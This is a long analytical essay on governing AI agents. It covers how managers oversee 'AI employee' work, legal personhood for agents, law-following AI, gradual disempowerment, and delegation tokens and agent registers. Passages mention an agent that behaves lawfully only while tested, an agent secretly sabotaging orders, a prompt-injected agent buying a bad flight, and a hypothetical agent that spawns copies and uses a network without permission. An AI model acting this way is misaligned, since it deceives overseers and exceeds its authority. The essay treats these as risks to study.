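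The researchers first surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 23 percent of whom said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. About a week later, 857 of the 1,261 completed an experiment, and the researchers analysed the 813 who passed an attention check. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with errors planted in them. Finance managers received budgets, and human resources managers received job descriptions.

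The documents were the same for everyone in each field, but the researchers randomly varied who had supposedly drafted them. Some managers read that they had used an AI tool. Others read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them and appeared on the organisational chart, or from Alex, a human employee in the same position. The researchers scored each review with a measure called F1, which in its usual form is

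F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the manager's flags that marked real errors and R is the share of the errors that the manager found. Managers therefore couldn't score well just by flagging everything.

Across the whole sample, the AI employee label had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. It did have effects among managers whose organisations already put AI agents on their charts:

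| Outcome in these organisations | "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Review accuracy (F1, from 0 to 1) | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Managers requesting another review | 50% | +22 points |
| Accountability managers assigned to themselves | 51% | −9 points |
| Accountability managers assigned to the AI system | 19% | +8 points |

Accuracy fell by about 16 percent of its starting level. It did not fall in the same way when the supposed author was a human employee, so the word "employee" alone can't explain the drop. Wiles and colleagues suggest that managers shift responsibility to an AI employee even though nobody can discipline it. In an interview, one manager said of an AI error, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology".

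These results call for caution. If 23 percent of the 813 managers came from organisations with agents on their charts, the subgroup had about 190 people, or roughly 60 for each label. An effect that appears in one small group but not overall is more likely to be a fluke than one that appears throughout. These organisations were also more often large and in technology or finance, which might explain the effect. That is less likely because Wiles and colleagues found no similar pattern when they divided the managers by AI use, industry or company size.

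The rise in requests for another review is also ambiguous. Managers earned a reward for requesting one if they had found fewer than half of the errors and paid a penalty if they had found most of them, so those who had reviewed badly were often right to ask for help. The rise would indicate weaker oversight only if managers expected someone else to do the careful reading.

The public version is less cautious. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), which summarizes the team's Harvard Business Review article, cites a study of more than 1,200 managers and says they identified 18 percent fewer errors when the AI was an "employee". It also reports the 9- and 8-point shifts in accountability without mentioning that they appear only in the subgroup in the working paper.

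Wiles and colleagues recommend naming a person who is responsible for each agent's work and setting standards for reviewing it. Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that they were not advising firms to keep AI off their organisational charts. Emma Wiles, quoted in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, worries that everyone will say "the agent did it, that’s not my problem". A company would still be legally responsible for a careless payment, even if it had given the software a job title.

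### Whether agents should be legal persons

Making an agent a legal person would go much further than putting it on a chart. A legal person can own property, make contracts and owe compensation. Companies are legal persons, and lawyers have discussed the same status for AI systems since at least 1992, when Lawrence Solum published an influential article on it. One argument for it runs as follows:

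1. Several parties contribute to what an agent does, and a victim may be unable to prove which of them was at fault.
2. If the agent were a legal person with its own money or insurance, the victim could claim from it directly.
3. The law already treats companies this way, so a legal person need not be human or conscious.

The property company could then collect its €1,000 from the agent's fund and leave the plumber, the software firm and the developer to argue about who should refill it.

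Victims could recover only what was in the fund unless they could also claim from the owner. If the owner put in €10,000 and the agent caused €200,000 of losses, the fund would cover 5 percent. People can abuse companies in the same way, but courts can fine or imprison a company's directors for their own misconduct. Fining an agent would change its behaviour only if somebody had trained it to value money, which would bring back the conflict of interest that Kolt describes.

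Pope Leo XIV objected to legal personhood for AI on 30 October 2026, in a speech at the Vatican to AI scientists and other experts. He said it "risks obscuring human responsibility" and would leave people who suffer harm to confront "a faceless entity", according to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*. Perfil's *León XIV alertó sobre el poder de los agentes de IA* (2026) reports that he wants responsibility for agents' actions to rest firmly with their human creators. He also said AI systems have no experiences or bodies and feel neither joy nor pain.

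His remark about joy and pain is a reason not to give agents rights for their own sake. It has little bearing on personhood as a way of paying victims, since companies are legal persons and don't feel anything either. His point about responsibility is more relevant, because everyone behind an agent with its own legal identity could officially blame the agent. Managers in the experiment seem to have shifted some of the blame when the agent had only a name and a place on the organization chart.

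Requiring firms that hire out agents to carry insurance would achieve the same thing as giving an agent personhood and an insured fund, without making the agent a person. Someone who favours personhood could argue that the property company already faces three parties who can all blame one another, and that a fund would be easier to deal with. The fund could pay first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault, so people would remain responsible. Placing responsibility only on an agent's creators would be too narrow, because a user can cause harm by giving a bad instruction, as the plumber would have done if he had told the agent to bill early.

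Legal personhood looks most useful when a victim can't find anyone behind the agent. Kolt quotes the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, who compares agents that nobody can identify or switch off to forgotten satellites that have become space junk. But an agent that nobody admits to owning probably won't have money or insurance, so the right to sue it would be worth very little.

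## What is lost when an agent takes a post held by a person

Some critics expect public offices to lose something if agents replace their staff, even when every decision is correct. Insurance can compensate a customer for a false invoice, but it cannot help with this kind of loss.

Researchers can compare the work a person in a post produces, such as decisions, letters or edited articles, with an agent's work, as the Remote Labor Index does for freelance projects. But this comparison may miss that the person also deals with cases that fit no category, gives reasons that others can challenge, and can refuse to carry out an order.

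### A caseworker and an equally accurate agent

Suppose an office decides 100,000 housing benefit claims a year, and its caseworkers get 95 percent of them right. An agent also gets 95 percent right and costs far less. If only the output mattered, the office would lose nothing by replacing the caseworkers.

However, equal accuracy can hide different mistakes. Suppose 5,000 of the claims are unusual, such as one from a grandmother who has taken in two children without a court order. The errors might fall like this:

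| Wrong decisions | Ordinary claims (95,000) | Unusual claims (5,000) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Agent | 2,500 | 2,500 | 5,000 |

An agent that replaces a caseworker might decide ordinary claims more accurately but get half of the unusual ones wrong, compared with one in ten for the caseworker. These figures are invented, but there is reason to expect the pattern. Henry Farrell and his co-authors point out in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that developers who train a statistical model for good average performance accept worse results in rare cases in exchange for better results in common ones. The model may also give no sign that it can't handle a case, whereas a caseworker can at least notice that she has never seen such a claim and ask a colleague.

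An agent could also handle unusual claims better than a caseworker. A model that has read every regulation may apply an obscure one more accurately than someone who last saw it in training. Caseworkers also differ, so one may approve a claim that another would reject. Copies of an agent are likely to be more consistent, and the office can correct all of them at once. Before replacing anyone, an office should therefore measure accuracy on unusual claims separately.

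Claimants also need to be told the reasons for a decision. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer a hearing before it stops someone's welfare payments, and that whoever decides must state the reasons and the evidence. An agent can easily write a letter stating both, but the letter may not reflect how the agent reached its decision, as is true of any model's stated reasoning.

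A judge hearing an appeal mostly checks whether the facts in the letter are true and the rule applies, so it matters less whether the letter describes how the agent actually decided. Caseworkers also rationalise their decisions. The danger is that a plausible letter could conceal the real reason for a rejection, such as the claimant's surname. A prejudiced caseworker could write the same letter, but a lawyer could question her under oath. The office can test an agent in a way it can't test a person, by submitting the same claim again under a different surname and seeing whether the answer changes.

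An appeal also needs someone who might decide differently. If a copy of the same agent reads the grandmother's objection, it may well repeat the mistake.

An agent's record on ordinary claims doesn't show the office whether it would refuse an unlawful order. If a new minister secretly told the office to reject every claim from a district that voted against him, some caseworkers might refuse, and one might call a journalist. An agent that had faithfully followed the rules for ten years might carry out the order.

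### Agents in public offices today

Public bodies mostly use AI for narrower work than a caseworker's. When they use it to process surges in demand, it usually handles only one step. The US Food and Drug Administration uses an AI assistant called Elsa for parts of its approval work, and employees have said it makes up studies.

Even an assistant makes choices that can affect a decision. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that compiles evidence for a policy document and so chooses what to include and how to present it. Similarly, a caseworker who reads only an agent's summary of a 300-page file will consider only the facts from the file that the agent selected.

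An office can learn little from published tests about how well an agent would do such work. Rystrøm and colleagues used a language model, with checks by experts, to review 1,304 papers on tests of agents. They found no test that used realistic public-sector tasks, linked them into whole processes, and also reported cost and fairness as well as success. They note that people who reviewed earlier failures, such as the Dutch benefits scandal, often blame governments for concentrating on the decision itself and neglecting the steps before and after it.

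Oversight is also poorly suited to agents. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) draws on interviews with six officials from six German agencies. Specialist units for data protection, security and accessibility approve a project when it starts or changes and then largely leave it alone. Only one official knew of a body in their organisation that dealt specifically with AI and had formal authority.

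An agent may handle each case differently, so somebody has to keep monitoring it, whereas one-off approval may be enough for software that does the same thing every day. Schmitz and colleagues conclude that much of this monitoring will fall to the staff who use the agents, many of whom already have heavy workloads and little technical training. The study draws on six officials, all recruited through a course on AI in government, who can't represent every public body. But the mismatch they describe between one-off approval and the need for continuous monitoring doesn't depend only on German administrative practice.

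The law limits automated decisions mainly by requiring a person to be involved. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions with legal effects that are based solely on automated processing. A human signature does not necessarily meet this requirement. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. An official who has to sign 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each, so the agent may in practice be making the decisions.

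Germany's general law on administrative procedure allows fully automated decisions only where legislation permits them and the office has no discretion. Its law on social benefits is looser, allowing them whenever there is no reason for an official to handle the case individually. The office must still consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automated process would have missed, which would protect the grandmother if she knew which facts to mention. The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess eligibility for public benefits as high-risk and requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

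### Whether AI destroys institutions

Some critics think that neither testing nor oversight can make AI safe for public offices. Hartzog and Silbey (2025), in *How AI Destroys Institutions*, call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions", by which they mean the rule of law, universities, the press and democracy itself. The two law professors' argument has three premises:

1. Institutions depend on expertise, on decisions that people can question, and on human cooperation.
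2. AI systems, when people use them as designed, erode all three.
3. Better rules and better design cannot repair this.

A hospital works because doctors pass on what they know, everyone understands who is responsible for a decision, and staff share a purpose beyond their own tasks.

For the second, Hartzog and Silbey rely on the idea of affordances, the uses that an object's design encourages. AI encourages people to hand over work that needs skill. Employees pass on know-how when one takes over from another, and this stops if an agent does the job. Staff get less practice when the agent is right and have to fix its mistakes when it is wrong. Agents that took Matplotlib's beginner tasks would have a similar effect. But the evidence for lost skills is still early, and some of it is self-reported by workers.

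Hartzog and Silbey illustrate how AI closes decisions to challenge with an imagined notice demanding $100,000 in back taxes. The government cannot explain how its AI system arrived at the sum, but assumes that the system is unbiased and makes no errors. Nobody should have to accept such a notice. But the example counts only against systems that give no reasons. An agent that listed the undeclared income and the relevant rule would give the taxpayer something to dispute.

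They also think that AI isolates people, partly by flattering them and partly by replacing contact with colleagues. In one study they cite, 42 percent of workers who received sloppy AI-generated work saw the sender as less trustworthy. This shows that careless use damages trust, but not that careful use does. Their further claim that AI rarely produces original ideas is harder to defend now, given Claude's recent advance in mathematics.

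The argument depends mostly on the third premise, because without it the first two would only be reasons to regulate AI. Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson propose that offices keep clear human accountability, let staff check that AI systems work, and leave AI out wherever it would harm an office's legitimacy. Hartzog and Silbey reply that people who are short of time or money weaken such safeguards, and that nobody can resist shortcuts forever.

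The experiment in which some managers reviewed an "AI employee" less carefully gives this a little support. But such pressure is not new, and offices that face it still run audits and require a second signature on large payments. Hartzog and Silbey also seem to leave room for rules, since they predict social dissolution only if no rules limit AI's spread. In a podcast with the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, *Is AI a Death Sentence for Civic Institutions?* (Rozenshtein, Silbey and Hartzog, 2026), they discussed this tension between a sweeping diagnosis and modest remedies. They also discussed the case for building tools for particular institutions. Building such tools would make little sense if no design could help.

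Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, disputes the second premise. The claim that AI erodes institutions implies that they would be better without it, and Perlman asks what they are being compared with. According to the abstract of his response, which appears in *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, Hartzog and Silbey seem to compare AI with institutions as they ought to function. Someone in the long queue for Hesse's social courts, for example, can't choose an attentive judge next week over an agent.

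Paul Horwitz, who reviewed both papers for Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss recent scholarship, mentions two reasons for caution about Perlman. Suffolk is enthusiastically adopting AI, and Perlman disclosed that Claude helped him draft the text, though neither fact makes Perlman's question a bad one. Horwitz adds that respect for institutional roles was declining well before AI. In 2020, for example, New York Times reporters revolted against the editor of the newspaper's separate opinion section, and the publisher gave in to them.

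Perlman's question works well for delays and errors, which an office can measure before and after it brings in an agent, but it is harder to apply to refusal, which may matter only once in several decades. A five-year trial might show that the agents were faster and fairer without ever including the minister's order. Horwitz contrasts Perlman's weighing of costs and benefits with a precautionary approach to losses that might be catastrophic and irreversible. Precaution makes more sense for a post with power over prisoners or soldiers than for one that issues parking permits.

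Farrell and his co-authors take a less dramatic view, regarding AI as a social technology, a way of reorganising relations between people, like markets and bureaucracies. All three compress a complicated world into manageable summaries, such as a price or a benefits form with boxes for "parent" and "legal guardian" but none for the grandmother. Her difficulty began with the form, long before anyone thought of using an agent, and the caseworker helped because she could consider what the form left out.

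On this view, an agent's effect depends on how its summaries combine with the office's. An agent might let the grandmother explain her situation in her own words and find the rule that fits, or it might force her into the nearest category faster than before. Farrell and his co-authors expect AI to relieve some problems, worsen others and create new ones, as earlier social technologies did. This fits the evidence better than the prediction that AI will destroy institutions, but it gives officials less guidance on what to do.

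### Officials who can refuse

In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported missiles coming from the United States. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, disobeyed orders and did not alert his superiors to an attack, and the report turned out to be an error. Hartzog and Silbey use his case to show that institutions sometimes need a person with the courage to disobey. It illustrates a more general argument about government:

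1. A large abuse of power needs many people to carry it out.
2. Some of them may refuse, whether from conscience or from fear of prosecution.
3. Leaders know this, so it limits what they attempt.
4. An agent that simply obeys would not refuse.
5. Replacing officials with such agents would therefore make abuses easier.

If an order needs n officials and each independently has a chance q of refusing, the chance that all of them comply is

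(1 − q)ⁿ.

If each of 200 officials independently has a 2 percent chance of refusing an order, the chance that none of them refuses is about 1.8 percent. If agents that never refuse replace 190 of the officials, that chance rises to about 82 percent.

The calculation overstates how well human officials guard against bad orders. Officials take their cue from one another, leaders can choose willing ones, and a single refusal seldom stops an order. Leaders found enough people to carry out many of history's worst abuses. Refusal isn't always admirable either, as when a registrar won't marry a couple who can legally marry. Still, each extra person is a potential witness, so a leader who needs 200 people has more trouble keeping a secret than one who needs ten.

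Premise 4 is open to challenge, because developers can train agents to refuse. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, quoted in the California Law Review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, instructs the model not to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even at Anthropic's own request. The constitution compares such a refusal to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. But *Claude's constitution* covers Anthropic's general-access models, and the company has some specialised models that don't fully fit it. A government could also choose a more compliant model from another developer.

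A further problem is that copies of one model tend to react alike to the same order. Suppose each of the 190 agents also has a 2 percent chance of refusing. If they are all copies, they provide about as much protection as one official, and the chance that everyone complies is still about 80 percent. If the model does refuse, all 190 agents stop work together, which human officials rarely manage. Whoever trains the model therefore has a great deal of influence over what the government can do.

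### Agents that follow the law

Governments could base an agent's refusals on law instead of leaving them to developers' choices. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Law-Following AI* that agents in high-stakes posts, above all in government, should refuse illegal orders from the people they serve. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their principals and obey the law only when breaking it would harm those principals too much. Under the proposal, the law would give agents duties but no rights, so they would not become legal persons.

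One example is a US prison warden whose prisoner needs daily medicine to avoid permanent damage to their eyesight. The prisoner insults a guard, and the warden forges a doctor's note so that the pharmacist withholds the medicine. The prisoner can sue a human warden for violating constitutional rights, and the state will probably pay the damages. If the warden were an agent, there might be nobody to sue. The statute that allows such suits covers only a "person", the medical staff may not be liable because the agent deceived them, and some states are immune from such claims.

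Legislators could close that gap by making the state pay damages. But damages wouldn't restore the prisoner's sight, and the threat of punishment that deters a human warden doesn't deter an agent. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want agencies to show that an AI agent follows the law before giving it certain posts. They also suggest that courts could set aside official orders from AI henchmen.

The proposal has several unsolved problems, many of which O'Keefe and colleagues list. The law is often unclear. An agent could predict how a court would rule, but many questions about executive power never reach a court. The US president can also issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, and it is uncertain whether an agent working there could reject one. If it couldn't, a president might only need to declare an order lawful for the agent to follow it.

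AI agents' obedience to the law could itself concentrate power. If one district judge could change how every government agent reads a statute, a mistaken ruling would take effect everywhere at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

Many laws were also written for human offenders. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that concepts such as intent don't easily apply to AI, and that something harmless when one person does it may cause damage when agents do it at great speed or scale. Agents' mass requests to government websites may be an example.

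An agent might also follow the law while its overseers are testing it and stop when they relax. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), which examines the proposal's legal and technical foundations, raises this among other worries. A test would have to include realistic unlawful orders without the agent being able to tell that it was a test.

Even an agent that always followed the law would not refuse every order a person might refuse. It would carry out a cruel order that was legal, and a ruler who controlled the legislature could legalize an order before giving it. Petrov's orders were presumably lawful, so an agent in his place might have reported the false alarm as an attack. Law-following AI would be a better safeguard against the minister who wants to punish a district, because rejecting valid claims for political reasons is plainly illegal.

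It also matters whether an agent refuses openly or accepts the work and quietly does it badly. When a caseworker tells the minister "I won't do this", the minister can explain the order, replace her or back down, and a court may later decide who was right. If she has misunderstood the order and quietly loses files instead, nobody can correct her. People living under a tyranny may have good reason to resist in secret, since open refusal can be fatal, but an agent does not have that excuse. If it secretly resists an order for a mistaken reason, thousands of copies may do poor work without their supervisors knowing.

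### Whether institutions would still need people

Governments need people for more than carrying out orders. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this need is much of the reason why governments serve people at all. In outline:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way deliberately, for example by voting, and also because these systems depend on human work and cooperation.
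3. As AI replaces people, that dependence weakens, and people's influence weakens with it.
4. The systems reinforce one another. Firms that profit from replacing workers, for instance, can use the money to influence policy.
5. People could therefore lose control of all of them, perhaps permanently, without any AI system trying to seize power.

In the worst case, people would be unable to secure even basic necessities. This could happen even if nobody gave a malicious order and each office replaced its caseworkers for the sensible reason that agents were cheaper and made fewer mistakes.

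Kulveit and colleagues apply this to taxes and security forces as well as to officials. A state that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them and keep them productive, and one that needs soldiers can't mistreat their families too badly. The nearest existing comparison is the rentier state, which depends on revenue such as oil money. Its rulers can buy the loyalty of important groups and give less attention to everyone else. If taxes on AI companies funded most of a government's budget, its leaders might be in a similar position.

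Norway's example suggests the outcome isn't inevitable. It has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, probably in part because it was one before it found the oil. But Norway still taxes its people and relies on their work, so it doesn't show what would happen in a state that did neither.

Pensioners are a better counterexample to the idea that states look after people because they need their labour. Most no longer work, and none are likely to be conscripted, yet many governments spend heavily on them because they vote. Voting may therefore protect people whose work nobody needs. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that elections depend on officials who count the votes and soldiers who accept the result, and that agents might one day do both jobs. The argument from refusal therefore matters here too, because voting protects people less if no official or soldier would refuse an order to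 ignore the result.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Progress has been fast enough to make this plausible for now. But governments may not hand over posts as quickly as models improve, because organisations have changed slowly so far. Pay for labour has made up about 60 percent of US GDP for more than a century, and a long fall in that share would be an early sign that the scenarios were coming true.

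A slow change would give voters time to respond, but it might be hard to notice. No single replacement would end democracy, so there might never be an obvious moment to object. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome. Because a post is easier to keep than to win back, a legislature could at least decide in advance which posts must stay with people, starting with those whose holders count votes, command armed forces or imprison someone.

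A legislature might also want to let agents complete tasks but not govern. That line is clear when an agent translates a letter, but not when it decides benefit claims. Each claim is a task, and deciding one governs nobody. But when an agent decides 100,000 a year, its treatment of unusual claims settles questions that legislators may never have considered, such as whether grandmothers without court orders get housing benefit. Two human caseworkers might have raised such a question by disagreeing about a file, but copies of one agent are less likely to disagree.

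## Identifying and registering agents

A law that reserves a post for people works only if somebody can check that a person is doing the job. Many ordinary rules also depend on identifying who is acting. A marketplace that bans a dishonest seller has to recognise that seller if they come back, and a customer who has paid a false invoice has to know whom to sue. Ratings mean little if a seller can escape a bad one by opening a new account.

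Limits on use have the same weakness. The software project DataFusion allows each outsider three open pull requests, but in practice it applies the limit to each account. If one person's agents opened 1,000 accounts, they could have 3,000 requests open without any account exceeding the limit. At two hours per review, volunteers with a total of 20 hours a week would need almost six years to review them all. The limit would work if the project could tell that one person was behind all the accounts, even without knowing the person's name.

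### Four things a site may want to know

When eBay locked Alex Wennerberg's account, its check had correctly detected automated activity, but eBay needed to know whether Wennerberg had sent the agent. A method that can detect automation may be useless for determining who sent an agent, and vice versa, though people often treat the two as one question.

| What the site wants to know | How it could find out | What it could then do |
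|---|---|---|
| Whether the visitor is an agent | Bot detection, or a label the agent sends | Apply its rules on automated use |
| Which agent it is | An ID for the agent | Look up past incidents, or block that agent |
| Whom the agent acts for | Authenticated delegation | Count requests per person, or find someone to sue |
| Whether the visitor is human | Proof of personhood | Reserve a discussion or a vote for people |

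An ID for each agent would not help DataFusion much, because 1,000 agents could each show a different, genuine ID. The project would need to know who the agents were acting for.

Proof of personhood is a credential showing that its holder is a unique human, without revealing who that person is. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) points out that it does not identify AI systems. CAPTCHAs, the tests that ask visitors to pick out traffic lights or that track their mouse movements, are meant only to detect non-human visitors, and software has become better at passing them.

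A person can also obtain a proof of personhood and then let an agent use it. Requiring one when an account is registered shows that a human opened the account, but not that a human writes the messages posted from it. But if each person can get only one credential, nobody can open 1,000 accounts. Proof of personhood is therefore better at enforcing per-person limits than at keeping agents out.

### How authenticated delegation works

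*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) builds on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, protocols people already use when they log in to a site with a Google account or let a calendar app read their flight bookings. Both rely on tokens, small pieces of data that one computer issues and another can check. Suppose a user wants an agent to buy one plane ticket for at most €400 by Friday.

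1. The user logs in to an identity provider, such as Google, which issues a token with information about the user.
2. The user registers the agent with the provider. The agent gets its own token, with an identifier and perhaps a description of what it can and can't do. The company that supplies the agent can handle this step in the background.
3. The user signs a third token, the delegation token, which refers to the other two and lists the limits: one ticket, €400, Friday.
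4. The agent presents the tokens to the airline's site.
5. The site checks that the signatures are genuine, that the tokens belong together, that the purchase is within the limits and that the user has not withdrawn the delegation. If so, it sells the ticket.
6. The delegation expires on Friday. The user can also revoke it earlier, after which any site that checks will refuse the agent.

The agent never needs the user's password, and the airline's records show that an agent made the purchase on the user's behalf. Revocation depends on sites checking often enough that the agent is still authorized. A site that checked only at login might keep serving the agent after the user had withdrawn its authority.

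The agent's own token can prevent some mistakes. South and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses a text-only agent to suggest diagnoses from patients' records. One record includes a specialist's video assessment, which the agent can't process. It bases its diagnosis on the text alone, and the doctor overlooks its standard warning that it did not use all the information. If the token had listed the agent's limitations, the records system could have prompted a person to review the video.

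Software can enforce a limit only if the limit is exact, so keeping an agent out of a folder is easier than checking whether it is drafting a fair report. South and colleagues therefore recommend restricting mainly which files, accounts and tools an agent can use. A language model could translate an instruction such as "stay out of the financial folders" into exact permissions for the user to approve, but it may mistranslate and the user may not notice. *Back to the Future*, a post by staff of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that when agents ask for permission too often, people learn to click "allow" without reading.

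### What authenticated delegation cannot show

A valid delegation token shows that the user gave the agent authority, but not that the agent will use it well. If a hidden instruction on a web page led the agent to buy a bad flight for €399, every check would still succeed. Andrew Bird could have given his agent a valid token for managing his gym bookings, but the token would have protected the stranger on the waiting list only if it limited the agent to Bird's own bookings and the gym's software enforced that limit.

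The site also can't always tell who is presenting a token. Many of the tokens and keys agents carry today work for anyone who has them, according to NIST, and people leave them unprotected in files and logs. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) reports that a breach at Moltbook, a social network for agents, exposed 1.5 million agent tokens. Early expiry limits the damage from theft, and some newer protocols require the holder to prove it also has a secret key. In September NIST (2026) published final guidelines to help organisations protect tokens from attackers.

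None of this affects an agent that logs in with its user's password, as many do. NIST's staff expect people to keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also the easiest. Industry groups are looking at ways to give agents their own credentials, tied to the user's identity, but this work is at an early stage.

Payment companies have made more progress. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a Google protocol that ties the user's signed approval to the contents of a particular transaction, so an agent shouldn't be able to reuse the approval for something else. Visa has a protocol that lets merchants authenticate agents, and OpenAI and Stripe have one for checkout. Merchants choose whether to adopt these protocols.

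### What a register of agents would hold

A delegation token may last for only one task, whereas a register would keep a lasting record of the agent. Registration can also be a condition of taking part in a market. Hadfield and Koh note that in ancient Athens a man had to be a registered citizen to own land or use the courts to enforce a contract. For AI agents, they suggest that a state could either require every agent that makes contracts to be registered to an identified person or organisation that is responsible for it, or make the agent a legal person.

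To identify or register agents, somebody has to decide what counts as one agent. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in 2030 in which someone lets Claude speed up a slow internet connection. Claude makes 17 copies of itself, which bring in a GPT-based service and a group of small, cheap agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection. A register could list the original Claude and its copies as one agent or as 18.

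Chan and colleagues would give an ID to each instance, which is roughly one user's chat session with an AI system. They chose this small unit because two sessions with the same model can behave differently, for instance if an attacker has hijacked one of them. If each of Muse's roughly 2.5 million daily users started four sessions a day, Meta would need about ten million new IDs daily. No public office could review that many, but the company that runs the AI system (the deployer) could issue them automatically.

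Each agent's ID would contain or link to a description of the system, a list of past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created it or were created by it. If an agent made scam phone calls through a dozen sub-agents, investigators could follow the links from one call back to the user who started it. But a user could break the chain by manually copying text from one session into another.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a proposal by the legal scholar Kevin Werbach to register agents at different levels, modelled on company law. At the basic level, an agent would get only an identifier. At the standard level, the register would also record what the agent is for, who is responsible for deploying it, what data it may use and how autonomous it is. Deployers would receive legal protections in return, which would give them a reason to register.

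Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or A-corp, which people would own and AI agents would run. The law would treat an action as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate, which would lead back to the human owners. Officials would not need to know how many agents were running the company. The agents in charge would have to be careful about sharing the certificate, because an agent with different goals could spend the company's money or make it liable for a crime.

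This might suit agents that run a business for years, but it is a poor fit for an assistant such as Muse, which spends its user's money on its user's errands and has no assets of its own to protect.

Registers also need a policy on old mistakes. Hadfield and Koh ask whether an agent that once broke a contract, perhaps by accident, should stay on a blacklist permanently. Long records help deter cheating, but they can also lead customers to give too much business to the few agents whose records are long and favourable. An agent's record may also go out of date, because its developer can replace the underlying model overnight. Chan and colleagues would change the system's identifier when that happens. This would warn customers that the old record may no longer apply, but it could also let an agent escape a bad reputation by upgrading. A record attached to the person or company responsible for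 the agent would still apply after the change.

### What removal from a register would mean

If a deployer runs the agent, sites that receive its spam can report its ID, and the deployer can investigate and shut the agent down entirely.

An agent on a private machine may have no deployer. Its user can download a model, modify it and run it at home. If the agent were removed from a register, it would keep running and could still read public web pages, send emails and log in with its user's password. Removal would matter only where a shop, bank or telephone company checked the register and refused to deal with unlisted agents. It might well stop a purchase, because the bank could decline the payment, but it would do little to stop the agent from flooding a town council with emailed complaints.

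Some people run their own agents for good reasons, such as keeping their data at home. Chan and colleagues note that banning every unregistered agent might lock these people out of services or force them to use a deployer. They suggest a free, automated way to obtain IDs, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates that websites need for secure connections. But if the service didn't check who was applying, someone whose agent had been removed could get it a new ID within minutes.

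For now, Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments with IDs, mainly for agents that make large financial transactions or contact people. Agents without IDs could still use services, perhaps at a slower rate. That seems sensible while so few sites could check an ID.

### Privacy, exclusion and control

An identity provider that handles every login can learn a lot about its users. It could see, for example, that someone's agent had visited a debt adviser, a clinic and a trade union on the same afternoon. Sites could also use long-lasting IDs to track agents across the web, as they use cookies to track people.

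One remedy is to let agents prove that somebody has authorised them without revealing who. South and colleagues describe verifiable credentials, signed digital statements that let a user disclose only the necessary parts. An agent could show that its user was an adult and had authorised a purchase without giving the user's name. An identity provider could also give each site a different pseudonym for the same user. Each site would then recognise a returning user, but two sites could not match their records by comparing pseudonyms.

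DataFusion could use pseudonyms to limit each person to three requests without learning anyone's name, but only if each person could get just one pseudonym per site. South and colleagues allow a delegation to rest on just an email account, so someone with 1,000 email addresses could get 1,000 pseudonyms and again open 3,000 requests. To prevent that, an issuer would have to make sure that people signed up only once, perhaps by checking an identity document or scanning their faces. Users would then give up some privacy to the issuer, though the sites still would not learn who they were.

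Suing someone usually requires knowing who they are, so the issuer could keep a record of who is behind each pseudonym and disclose it only under a court order. But attackers could steal the record, and a government could demand it without good cause. Chan and colleagues warn of both dangers and suggest that including a user's identity may be appropriate only when the stakes are high. The risk may be worth taking for a large bank transfer, but not for a bug report.

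Identity checks can also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose a benefits office receives 3,000 junk requests from one person's agents and starts to require an official identity document. If 2 percent of its 100,000 genuine applicants have no acceptable document, the requirement shuts out 2,000 people, likely including homeless people and recent migrants, who may need the benefit more than most. The office could let them apply in person or accept confirmation from a social worker, but this would take staff time that the check was supposed to save.

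Whoever issues credentials gains power over everyone who needs them. Google could act as an identity provider, but it also makes AI agents, so it might be slow to register a rival's. If it suspended a user's account by mistake, all of that user's agents could lose access to every site at once. Verifiable credentials would reduce this power because banks, employers and public bodies could issue them too. But sites would still choose which issuers to trust, and many would find it easier to accept only a few large ones.

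### How people could get around the checks

People can lend their credentials, just as adults sometimes buy alcohol for minors. Let k be the number of requests a site allows each person, v the value of one request to someone who wants to exceed the limit, and b the price of borrowing another person's credential. Borrowing pays when

kv > b.

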